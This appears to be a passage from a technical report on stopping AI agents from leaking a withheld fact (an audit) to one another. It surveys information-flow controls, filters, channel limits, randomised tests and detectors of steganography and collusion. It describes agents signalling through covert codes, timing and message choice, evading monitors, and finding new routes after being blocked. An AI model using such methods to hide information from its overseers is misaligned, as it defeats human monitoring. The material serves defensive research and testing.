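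Known cases may also be unrepresentative because of how they were discovered. The outage at OpenAI exposed the agents' control of the store, and unusual network traffic alerted AISI. A supervisor who accidentally reveals that a case will be audited causes neither an outage nor unusual traffic, so small leaks like this could be much more common than the published incidents suggest.

An analyst also cannot simply add up the incidents of 2026. In Scientific American, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that people have lumped them together despite their different causes. In some, a testing error let a model reach an outside company, which can happen without any relay between agents.

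Cramton and Schwartz could calculate what share of bidders signalled because the FCC had recorded every bid, including those of firms that never signalled. A developer can do the same with complete records of what its agents write and read. OpenAI reviewed the agents' reasoning in one of the training runs behind its research model. During training, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply.

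## Trials of controls that block the flow of information

OpenAI erased its agents' message board and blocked the routes they had used, but within two days the agents were communicating by another route. Any control that blocks particular routes has this weakness, because agents may find one it doesn't cover. Information-flow control attaches the restriction to the information itself, so the restriction should hold whichever route the information takes. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1970s, and several groups have recently adapted it to AI agents.

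### Labelling the audit

In the audit example, the method has four steps:

1. The designer labels the audit record as restricted. A has clearance for restricted information, and B has clearance only for open information.
2. Whenever the system computes something from several inputs, the result takes the strictest label among them. A summary of ten open files and the audit record is therefore restricted.
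3. An action takes the label of whatever the choice depended on. If A's plan is to send a case to B early when an audit is coming, the sending is restricted, even though the case file is open.
4. Before anything reaches B, the system compares its label with B's clearance and refuses delivery if the label is stricter.

If the tracking misses nothing, B sees the same things whatever the audit record contains, which is noninterference.

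*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies these rules to a plan before any of it runs. A language model writes the whole plan in a small formal language, and a checker tracks the labels through it. Which branch of an "if" the plan will take isn't known until it runs, so the checker labels both. A refusal therefore depends only on the labels and reveals nothing about the audit. If a system instead blocked only the messages about real audits, B would learn about those audits from the missing messages.

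SPA also tracks integrity, or how far a value can be trusted. It treats a result as only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input, and it does not let an untrusted value control a sensitive action such as a payment. Most systems of this kind are mainly meant to stop prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text an agent will read. Prompt injection is a problem of integrity, whereas withholding a variable is a matter of confidentiality.

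Labels do little to prevent inference, because they spread only from a value to whatever the system computes from it. A client's size is a cause of the audit rather than something computed from it, so it carries no label, and B can still use it to guess about the audit.

### Why the labels spread

In an ordinary program, an analyst can see which inputs each output depends on. But *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that any part of a language model's input may affect any later word. A cautious system must therefore restrict everything A writes after reading the audit record, even a reply about the client's address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the result, usually called label creep, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

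The speed of label creep can be calculated for a single agent that remembers everything, because the first call that returns restricted data and every call after it carry the restricted label. If a task consists of 20 tool calls in random order and one returns restricted data, an average of 10.5 calls, or about 53%, carry the label. If four calls return restricted data, the first tends to come earlier, and the average rises to 84%.

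*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated label creep in teams of agents without using a language model. The simulation generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls and divided each among five agents. The best layout let agents that needed each other's results exchange them directly. With four restricted calls, routing everything through a coordinator labelled about 5 percentage points more of the calls than the best layout. A hierarchy added about 4 points and a ring about 3, while a fully connected team matched the best layout.

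Dividing the work among more agents also helped, as did giving the restricted calls to only a few of them. But in a fully connected team, the number of links a monitor has to watch grows with the square of the number of agents. Gregory and colleagues conclude that no layout prevents the loss entirely, so designers also need a safe way to remove labels.

The preference for direct links seems to conflict with the relay experiments, in which a protected value reached added agents more often in fully connected teams than in a team with a coordinator and six workers. The simulated agents passed on only what the next step required, but language models often pass on more. Direct links probably help only when something other than the agents' own discretion limits what they send.

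### Four systems and their costs

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks labels while the agent works. Girrens and Wang write that it combines the labels of everything the planning model has received and blocks any tool call that the combined label forbids. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that FIDES blocked every policy violation on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, and let the agent complete more tasks than simple label tracking did.

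CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), keeps untrusted data away from the planning model. It follows a pattern that *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) credits to Willison, in which one model can use tools but never sees untrusted data, and another reads untrusted data but has no tools. The first model writes a program from the user's request. Each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and a policy for each tool checks these records. The protection depends on the quality of those policies. Without them, CaMeL still separates the two models but does not check where data goes.

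SPA's planning model writes its plan once and never receives the results. When SPA stores a result for a later request, it also stores the label, which addresses relay through memory. Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with the model GPT-5.4-nano. Without the label checks, attacks succeeded in only 4 of 949 runs, so planning in advance had already stopped nearly every attack. With the checks, no attacks succeeded, but completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%.

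Most of that loss came from integrity checks, which rejected plans that used outside data in trusted actions. A designer who only wants to hide the audit could leave those checks out, so the loss might be much smaller. Girrens and Wang switched on both kinds of check together, so their experiment doesn't measure the difference.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in letting an agent's own model decide whether a disclosure is allowed. An outsider can present the disclosure as ordinary work, and the model may not recognise that there is a decision to make. The paper's three attacks of this kind extracted 44% to 76% of private items from an agent with a carefully worded consent procedure. In the most successful attack, the agent wrote nothing private, but the outsider could infer the facts from the entries it left unchanged in a shared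 document.

Their system, FlowSeal, moves the decision into ordinary code that intercepts every outgoing call. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient has no clearance, the code passes the message to a separate model. That model receives only the records and the proposed message, and outputs "safe" or "blocked". Under the same three attacks, leakage was between 0.5% and 2.3%. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information cannot reach a recipient without clearance unless the separate model makes a mistake.

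FlowSeal's labels identify which messages need checking, but the system depends heavily on that model to judge them. When the researchers replaced the model with a rule that blocked all those messages, the agent completed none of the harmless requests, an extreme case of label creep. When they let all those messages through instead, leakage under one of the attacks rose to 24.9%.

| System | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Main cost |
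|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | No tool call violates the policy for what the planning model has seen | Correct labels and policies | Some lost tasks, but fewer than with simple label tracking |
| CaMeL | Untrusted data cannot change the program, and values reach only permitted recipients | A correct and complete policy for each tool | Writing those policies |
| SPA | No plan runs if its labels violate the policy | Correct labels and policies, and no low-level side channels | Completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0% |
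| FlowSeal | No protected information reaches an uncleared recipient unless the checking model errs | A trustworthy agent, honest tools, no side channels and no prompt injection | 72.4% of harmless requests completed, against 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence |

FlowSeal's loss on harmless requests was small partly because none of those requests needed private data. In another test, where the owner of the data would consent if asked, FlowSeal delivered the data in 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for the prompt-based defences, because its agent asked for consent less often.

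Shim and colleagues also claim that FIDES relies on the language model to enforce its policies and would therefore fail against their attacks. They did not test this, and Girrens and Wang, as well as Ogundoyin and Ikram, describe FIDES as enforcing labels without relying on the model's judgement.

### Measuring influence instead of labelling everything

A label records only that an input may have affected an output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels that record how much information about an input each output carries. Geometric Information Flow (GIF) is an attempt to measure that amount inside a language model.

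The model represents each word of its input as a list of numbers. GIF estimates how much small random changes to the numbers for one passage would shift the model's probabilities for its next word. If the probabilities barely move, little information flows from that passage. The score is ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ), where τ is the size of the changes and each λᵢ measures how sensitive the output is to changes in one direction. It equals the capacity of a simplified channel that behaves like the model when the changes are small. Štorek and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that, for small enough changes, the score is, to a first approximation, at least as large as the true flow.

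In one example, a hiring agent reads a CV containing a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a high salary. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the planted instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the neutral text. A system with ordinary labels would mark the whole recommendation as untrusted because the agent had read the CV, without showing how much the planted instruction influenced it.

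These figures are not comparable with the capacities calculated for the audit, because GIF measures sensitivity to changes in the model's internal numbers, not how much of a secret gets out. Even the neutral text in the example scores 16, although the audit contains only one bit. The proof also covers only small changes around one prompt. Replacing "will be audited" with "will not be audited" is not a small change, so a low score would not prove that A's message is independent of the audit.

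GIF worked less well on confidentiality than on prompt injection. Štorek and colleagues tested whether it ranked the relevant words higher in runs where an agent broke the rules than in runs where it didn't. The average AUROC was 0.75 to 0.92 on two injection tests but 0.64 to 0.75 on a test of private information, depending on how many top-ranked words they counted. A method based on the model's attention scored 0.54 to 0.57 on the private information test. GIF needs access to a model's internals, but running it on a much smaller open model gave almost the same results on AgentDojo, so developers may be able to use GIF with closed models.

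*Sightline* (2026) tests one such method, which keeps an input's label on a tool call only if it estimates that information from the input reached that call. With an agent based on Qwen3-8B, the method removed 50.0% of the needless labels, known as label creep, and missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. It removed more label creep than the methods it was compared with, including GIF. With this method, the system no longer guaranteed that every restricted result kept its label.

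### A filter that considers the recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter called RECONS to stop the kind of unintended relay they had measured. It searches each message for protected values, using patterns, a program that recognises names and similar items, and a language model. It then checks whether the recipient is allowed to see each value. If not, it encrypts the value, substitutes a pseudonym, rewrites the passage or deletes it.

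One trial compared RECONS with other filters on 405 tasks that had not been used to develop it. In these tasks, protected values appeared 34,581 times where the recipient should not receive them and 303 times where it should.

| Filter | Forbidden values still disclosed | Permitted values still delivered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio, a standard privacy filter | 35.5% | 34.7% |
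| Blanket redaction of everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS delivered about 285 of the 303 permitted values, while blanket redaction delivered about 62, but RECONS did not prevent more disclosure. The 303 values came from only ten tasks, which is a narrow basis for RECONS's 94.1% delivery rate. The 0.0% in the top row is also puzzling, since a system without a filter should deliver every permitted value.

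RECONS never detected 95.5% of the forbidden values that it let through. For the other 4.5%, it could not identify the recipient, because only messages between agents and reads from shared memory name one. Better rules about recipients would therefore prevent few of the remaining leaks. Ogundoyin and Ikram also tried having the filter withhold a value from any agent that could pass it to an unauthorised one, but in a development test this would have blocked 14 of 17 permitted disclosures.

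RECONS is worst at detecting facts that depend on context, such as the audit. It missed 55.7% of contextual values, including diagnoses and legal strategies, far more than it missed of names or account numbers. Suppose A mentions every audit to B and says nothing about other cases, and the filter silently removes the mentions it detects. B then learns of 55.7% of the audits and earns about 0.78, which is 56% of the value of information.

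B does even better if the filter leaves a visible mark where it removed something. B can then detect an audit as easily from a message with a deletion as from one without, and it earns 1. Pseudonyms have a similar weakness. RECONS always replaces a given name with the same pseudonym, which works for names, but a yes-or-no fact would have only two pseudonyms, and B could soon learn from its rewards which one meant yes. To hide whether there is an audit, a filter has to produce the same text in both cases.

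The main test also excluded collusion and inference from indirect evidence. Ogundoyin and Ikram checked separately whether protected values could be recovered from text that did not state them, and confirmed no cases among 179,098 passages and pairs. This is mildly reassuring about details such as account numbers and diagnoses, but a yes-or-no fact takes much less evidence to infer.

### Restricting the channel

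A designer can reduce the number of ways an agent can write or time a message, instead of checking what the message says. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system in which agents can act on the outside world only through structured messages with fixed fields. A gateway pads outgoing messages to hide their size and controls when they leave. The design is meant to narrow hidden channels, not eliminate them.

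*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes and measures a working version of such controls. The monitor puts each message into a standard form, can have a model rephrase it, and can release messages at fixed intervals. Fixed intervals remove the sender's control over timing, while random delays only reduce how much information the timing can carry. The monitor also gives each destination a budget of suspicious bits that refills at a set rate, and it delays or cancels further suspicious messages once the budget is used up.

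Metere, who works at the company Enclawed, tested the monitor against fifteen programs that hide data in text, images or sound. The monitor reduced the measured capacity to zero for every channel except one, which it could not remove without ruining the images. The test covered only those fifteen programs, and agents that receive feedback can search for other codes, as they did when a paraphraser rewrote their messages from the start. The monitor may also miss a secret carried by the phrasing of an ordinary sentence, because its budget counts text that looks unusually random.

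Metere accepts that one bit can always leak, because an agent can choose whether to send a message, and the audit is only one bit.

Fixed forms have the same limit. A form that allows m different messages carries at most log₂ m bits, so a status field with the options "done" and "failed" can carry one bit, which is enough to reveal an audit. A form protects the fact only if something other than A determines what goes into the form. For example, code could copy the client's address from an open file, much as Lampson wanted the customer to calculate the bill.

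Batching can reduce the leak per case. Suppose A is allowed to send one yes-or-no status for a whole batch, at a fixed time, after seeing which cases will be audited. A helps B most by using the status to signal whether most of the cases will be audited, and B then treats every case in the batch accordingly. The table shows how much B gains.

| Cases in a batch | Capacity in bits per case | B's average reward | Share of the value of information |
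|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 8% |

Even one bit per hundred cases gives B 8% of the value. The calculation also assumes that A cannot choose the order of the cases. Ten cases can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways, so their order could carry almost 22 bits, more than twice what is needed to report all ten audits. The system therefore has to sort each batch itself. Batching also delays the work and prevents A from warning B about a problem with a particular case.

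Padding has had modest results where researchers have measured it, as in McDonald and Bar Or's tests on encrypted replies.

### When the sender chooses among permitted messages

The controls address different ways for a withheld variable to return:

| Control | Inference from permitted data | Unintended relay | Deliberate signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict labels, as in SPA | No, unless the designer also labels the clues | Yes, on every route that the system tracks | Yes, if the labels also cover A's choices and timing |
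| Labels with a checking model, as in FlowSeal | No | Mostly | Not if the message looks unrelated to the secret |
| Measured influence, as in GIF | No | Partly | Untested |
| Recipient-aware filter, as in RECONS | No | Yes, when it detects the value | No |
| Fixed forms, pacing and bit limits | No | Yes, if no field can hold the fact | Reduces it, but one free choice per case is enough |

FlowSeal and RECONS fail when A signals by choosing among messages that are each permitted. Unlike the monitor in the hidden-message experiments, FlowSeal's checking model is given the secret, but the coded summaries in those experiments would still look unrelated to the secret. FlowSeal excludes this case by assuming that the agent would not leak intentionally, an assumption that fails if A shares B's reward.

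GIF might do better in principle, because it measures whether the secret influenced A's wording, whatever that wording means. Štorek and colleagues tested it on planted instructions and ordinary privacy leaks, but not on hidden codes.

Strict labels can block this kind of signalling because they also apply to A's choice of message. But once A has seen the audit, it can't send B anything, even a warning about a bug. The designer can recover some of that help by splitting A's job between two agents, one that sees the audit record but has no way to reach B, and another that works with B but never sees the record. This is an extreme form of the arrangement that worked well in Gregory and colleagues' simulation, where a few agents handled all the restricted calls.

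The division works only if the labels cover every place where one agent can write and another can read. At OpenAI, those places would have included the directory names in a store meant for software packages.

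## Tests of whether a withheld variable still affects an agent

Designers can rarely be sure that they have labelled every place where agents can exchange information. A tester can reveal a leak in the finished system without a list of these places, by changing the withheld variable and checking whether the agent's decisions change with it.

### The randomised test

In the definition that Everitt and colleagues use, an agent responds to a variable if forcing it to another value would change the decision in at least one set of circumstances. For the audit example, a tester can turn this into an experiment:

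1. Toss a coin for each case to decide whether the auditor will check it, and enter the result where A normally finds it.
2. Let everything else happen as usual, including A's messages, the shared tools and the inputs that B is allowed to see.
3. Record whether B handles the case carefully.
4. Compare how often B is careful on audited and unaudited cases.

Because of the coin toss, the two groups differ systematically only in the audit and its effects. If B's behaviour differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the audit has affected B by some route.

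Suppose A sends B a message about each case that is right 60% of the time, and B follows it. B is then careful on 60% of audited cases and 40% of the others. A standard formula gives the number of trials per group needed to detect a gap between two rates p₁ and p₂:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a gap of that size, to 80%. For rates of 0.6 and 0.4, n is about 97.

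| How often the relay is right | Gap in careful work | Trials needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50 points | 15 |
| 60% | 20 points | 97 |
| 55% | 10 points | 392 |
| 51% | 2 points | About 9,800 |

In this example the gap equals B's share of the value of information, so the test also measures how much the leak is worth to B. But the test can miss a small leak. If B is careful half the time in both groups of 97, the 95% confidence interval for the gap reaches 14 percentage points, so B could be getting up to 14% of the value of knowing about audits.

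B might also learn of an audit and ignore it. To check, the tester can tell B about the audit, as peralice did with a line about a benchmark. If B's behaviour still doesn't change, the coin-toss experiment is no evidence that the audit stays hidden from B.

With software agents, the tester can also restart a run from a saved point and change only the audit. However, two runs may end differently even when the audit is the same. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) considers security tests repeated with a different hash seed, an arbitrary number unrelated to the task, and treats only effects above a measured noise floor as informative. A tester who compares pairs of runs therefore needs some pairs with the same audit value, to measure how often their outcomes differ.

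### What the test misses

Because a coin toss decides which cases are audited, the randomised test can't show whether B infers audits from client size. The tester therefore also has to compare B's behaviour on audited and unaudited cases in ordinary operation, when the auditor chooses the cases. If that gap is 60 points but the randomised gap is only 20, correlated inputs probably explain most of the difference. This may be innocent, since B may have good reasons to take more care with large clients.

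Rare triggers are easy to miss. Suppose A reports audits reliably, but only for one kind of case that makes up 1% of the total. The gap over all cases is one percentage point, and the tester would need about 39,000 trials in each group to detect it. One in seven experiments with 97 trials per group would include no such cases. A tester who suspects the trigger can test those cases separately, with only a few trials.

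Some variables can't be randomised. A tester can change the race stated on an application, but not the applicant's race or how it influenced which school they attended. It is even harder to randomise whether a model is being tested, because every trial that a tester sets up is a test. The tester can only vary what the model reads about its situation.

An agent that recognises the experiment may behave differently during it. The auditor can largely avoid this by tossing the coin for live cases, which look the same to B as any others. Agents may also need time to develop a code, so a test of newly started agents can miss a leak that will appear after 60 rounds. The auditor should therefore test agents with the histories they have built up in use.

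*Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) is about auditors who check a random share of an agent's actions to estimate how often it breaks the rules. As in the running example, the withheld fact is whether there is an audit. Zhu and colleagues measure the leak, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how much the distribution of the agent's observations differs with and without an audit. A relay that is right 60% of the time scores 0.2. They prove that the estimate can be too low by as much as this score multiplied by the share of actions that go unaudited. If the auditor checks half of the actions, then with the 60% relay the true violation rate could be up to ten percentage points higher than the estimate.

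In a simulation by Zhu and colleagues, an agent that knew which episodes were audited attempted a violation in 79.2% of all episodes, while the estimate was zero. On a monitor they built, the leak score ranged from at most 0.044 to at least 0.91 depending on what the agent did, so a test that runs B through a fixed script could miss most of the leak. They also note that a finite number of runs can show that a leak has at least a certain size but can't prove that there is none. They did not show that a real language model exploits such faint signals unprompted.

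### Finding the route

Once the randomised test finds a gap, the tester can look for the route by replacing one message, memory entry or tool result at a time. Developers already use this method to explain why agents fail. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, reruns everything after it and checks whether the run succeeds. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent produce the step again and measures how much the range of outcomes shifts. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a version for teams of agents, which fixes the history up to a decision and varies only what one agent says.

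When testing whether a message to B leaks the audit value, the best replacement is a message from a matching run with the opposite value. If B's behaviour follows the replacement, the message carries the fact. Dineen and colleagues used this method to show that their receiver was reading the sender's wording. Deleting a message is less conclusive, because B may treat the absence as a clue or do worse without the other information in it.

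Testing one route at a time can mislead when there are several. Suppose A's message and a shared log both reveal the audit. If the tester blocks either one, B still learns about the audit from the other, so neither seems to matter. In other cases, each route carries only half of what B needs. For example, one agent may say that odd-numbered cases will be checked while another gives B the case number. Blocking either route then removes the whole gap in B's behavior.

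| Routes left open | Gap if both hold the whole fact | Gap if each holds half |
|---|---|---|
| Message and log | 20 points | 20 points |
| Message only | 20 points | 0 |
| Log only | 20 points | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

*Causal Agent Replay* handles interacting steps with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. In both columns of the table, the message and the log would get ten points each. The averages therefore divide responsibility between the routes but don't show whether closing one would be enough. Ten possible routes have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test. A practical compromise is to block each route in turn, then block all of them and reopen each in turn. The second round reveals routes that duplicate one another.

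If the gap remains after the tester replaces every message and file, the tester should check what the replacements left unchanged, such as the timing of A's messages or the order of the cases.

### The steganographic gap

Replacing a message can show that it carries information about the audit, but not whether a monitor could have read that information in the message. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measure this by comparing a receiver, which may know a code, with a sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability that doesn't know it. Classical methods look for messages that differ from innocent ones, but nobody has a reliable sample of innocent messages from a language model, and messages in a good code may not differ from innocent ones.

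The comparison depends on usable information, which is how much a message raises the best expected reward that a particular reader can reach. This is the value of information for a reader of limited ability. An encrypted file may contain the answer, but it has no usable information for a reader who can't decrypt it. The steganographic gap is then:

gap = (receiver's reward with the message − receiver's reward without it) − (sentinel's reward with the message − sentinel's reward without it)

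Suppose B and the sentinel both score 0.5 on the audit task without A's message. With it, B scores 0.9 and the sentinel 0.6. The message raises B's score by 0.4 and the sentinel's by 0.1, so the gap is 0.3. Dividing by B's gain of 0.4 gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so three quarters of the message's usefulness to B is unavailable to the sentinel.

If A wrote "this one will be audited", both readers would score 1 and the gap would be zero, although the restriction would have failed completely. Because the gap detects concealment, a designer who wants to know how much has leaked should look at B's own gain instead.

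Anwar and colleagues tested the measure mainly on models that write reasoning and then use it themselves, so one model was both sender and receiver. As they enciphered a larger share of the words shown to the sentinel, using a simple cipher, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. They also trained models to track coin flips with private code words. The gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that knew none of the four code words, 0.29 for one that knew two, and about zero for an identical copy of the receiver. Finally, they trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, and the gap grew with the amount of training.

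A sentinel with more time to reason deciphered more, which reduced the gap. The researchers nearly eliminated the gap by training a paraphraser to make the coin-flip reasoning clear to the sentinel without changing the receiver's answers.

Another experiment shows that a withheld variable can still affect decisions when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summaries. In the training data, the decisions depended on the applicant's nationality. The researchers penalised any mention of nationality, but the model learned to convey the decision through a positive or negative tone. Both readers could predict the decision from the summaries with about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. Neither could identify the applicant's nationality. Asking the second model about nationality would therefore have revealed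 nothing, even though the summaries passed on nationality's effect on the decision.

The measure depends heavily on the sentinel. A sentinel less able than the receiver can make an ordinary difficult message look like a hidden one. The gap can also be negative if the weaker sentinel has more to gain from help, as happened when the researchers used a smaller model. They suggest trying several sentinels of different ability. The sentinel must also be trustworthy, because one that deliberately did badly would cause a false alarm.

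A copy of the receiver with its history erased is a convenient sentinel of equal ability. In Dineen and colleagues' ten Sol games, the receiver recovered 98.8% of secrets with its history and 26.2% without it. If both would score 25% by guessing without a message, the normalised gap is 0.98. The comparison fails when models share a code from the start, as Sol agents did with sentences about the weather, because the copy without history can read the code too.

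Anwar and colleagues list other limits. The tester must choose a task that depends on the hidden information. On one set of partly enciphered texts, the gap was large when the task was to spot remarks about being tested, but near zero when the task was to predict an answer, because the cipher left numbers readable. Poor prompting can make either reader seem less capable than it is, and a receiver that suspects a test can hide its advantage by underperforming. The measure also misses a receiver that acts on the message only after the test ends.

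### Detecting collusion across groups of agents

When agents from several organisations share a platform, no one can restart all of them or set every secret by coin toss. A platform operator may have only records of what the agents did. The August 2026 paper *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* designs a detector for this situation. It combines five kinds of evidence:

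- whether agents' outputs predict outcomes across repeated runs
- whether the results depend on which agent did what, checked by shuffling their identities
- unusual wording
- timing
- patterns of tool calls

The operator sets the alarm threshold using runs known to be free of collusion, so that only 1% or 0.1% of them trigger it. The paper gives no measured error rates for this detector and labels every number in its results tables an illustrative placeholder.

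The paper proves a limit on any detector that uses only the agents' records. If the false-alarm rate is α and the relative entropy between innocent and colluding records is ε (a measure of how different they are), the detector catches at most α + √(ε/2) of colluding groups. With α at 1% and ε at 0.005, that is 6%. The limit rises with more records. For 100 independent records of this kind, ε totals 0.5 and the limit is 51%.

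Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, measured the error rates of collusion monitors. Committees of three to eight agents discussed a choice in public for four rounds before voting, and some members had secret instructions to steer the group towards the worse-supported option. The researchers compared monitors on 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 runs without it. Several monitors were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The table shows how many attempts each monitor caught before the vote, with false alarms in 1% of the runs without collusion.

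| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Best reader of the agents' public positions | 5% |
| Published probe method, retrained on this task | 6% |
| Two language models reading the discussion | 10% and 25% |
| Probe trained on agents that freely chose whether to collude | 45% |
| Probe whose training included agents that refused to collude | 86% |

The last result is less impressive than it looks, because the probe mostly detected the secret instructions. The probe's AUROC for telling colluders from agents that had received the same instructions and refused fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when the instructions were removed from the text that the model processed. The published method, from *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), scores each agent and combines the scores for the group. It could not distinguish colluders from refusers.

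A shared reward can lead agents to relay a fact without any instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman also tested their best-scoring probe on another team's records of collusion that had emerged without instructions. The probe scored 0.50, no better than chance. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89 because those agents had colluded openly.

If one group in a thousand colludes, a monitor that catches 86% of attempts and falsely flags 1% of honest groups will be wrong in about 12 of every 13 alarms. Detection also fell when the agents knew about the monitor. With a slightly different way of combining the scores, the probe caught 87% of attempts by unwarned agents, 71% after a warning and 55% when the colluders had instructions to evade it.

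Statistical tests on real records can go wrong in simpler ways. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) analysed a German wiki that thousands of agents, identifying themselves as OpenAI models, used as a message board for about six weeks in 2026. Murtuza counted how often different agents edited the same page close together, then shuffled the agents' names to estimate how often this would happen by chance. The first result looked highly significant, but only because the program had already discarded every pair of edits by the same agent. The corrected test showed that edits by the same agent clustered together and showed no sign of coordination between agents.

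But the agents were coordinating. Murtuza found relay messages in 4,320 edits, nearly a third of the total. A search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33, and a search using the agents' own vocabulary found the rest.

A better-targeted test measures whether a receiver's actions depend on the messages it gets. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) did this for language models that exchanged numbers while playing games, comparing the real messages with whole sets of messages shuffled between runs. When the experimenters replaced the messages with random numbers as a check, none of 53 tests in single-round games found a significant link, so the method wasn't producing false positives there. But a link between messages and actions doesn't show that the messages carry a withheld fact. To show that, the tester needs to know the fact behind each message.

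### Reading messages and watching decisions

Suppose half of all cases are audited, and A ends each message with one of two stock phrases, using each half the time. B learns nothing from the phrase if A picks it at random, but learns of every audit if A picks it according to whether the case is audited. Each phrase appears in half the messages either way, so a monitor that doesn't know which cases are audited can't tell the difference, however carefully it reads them.

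*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. The paper also tests senders, built from a small language model, that routed incident reports while leaking one private bit about each. One sender's messages revealed the bit in all 8,192 test rounds, with almost no loss of routing accuracy. A monitor that knew how the sender worked had an AUROC of 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16. Against a second sender, designed to keep the overall mix of messages unchanged, the same monitor had an AUROC of 0.540, although the bit was recoverable in 97.7% of rounds.

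The monitor has no trusted record of which private fact lay behind each message. A tester who sets the audit by coin toss has that record, and can compare both A's messages and B's decisions with it. Comparing messages may locate a leak sooner, but the tester has to guess which feature of the message matters. Comparing decisions requires no such guess, and it measures what the restriction was meant to prevent.

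A test that examines decisions can't be run until they are made. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, a rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option identified successful collusion almost perfectly after the vote but was useless before it. Reading the discussion before the vote would often not have helped, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for that option in public.

Messages can also suggest collusion that never takes place. Nakamura and colleagues found agents that planned in writing to favour each other but then often chose actions that didn't. Across their 19 models, the rating of a pair's conversation correlated slightly negatively with the advantage the pair gained, but with so few models this is indistinguishable from no relationship. For a team like A and B, searching the messages for plain mentions of the audit takes little effort and can stop a leak before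 it affects many cases, but the coin-toss experiment is still necessary if the search finds nothing.
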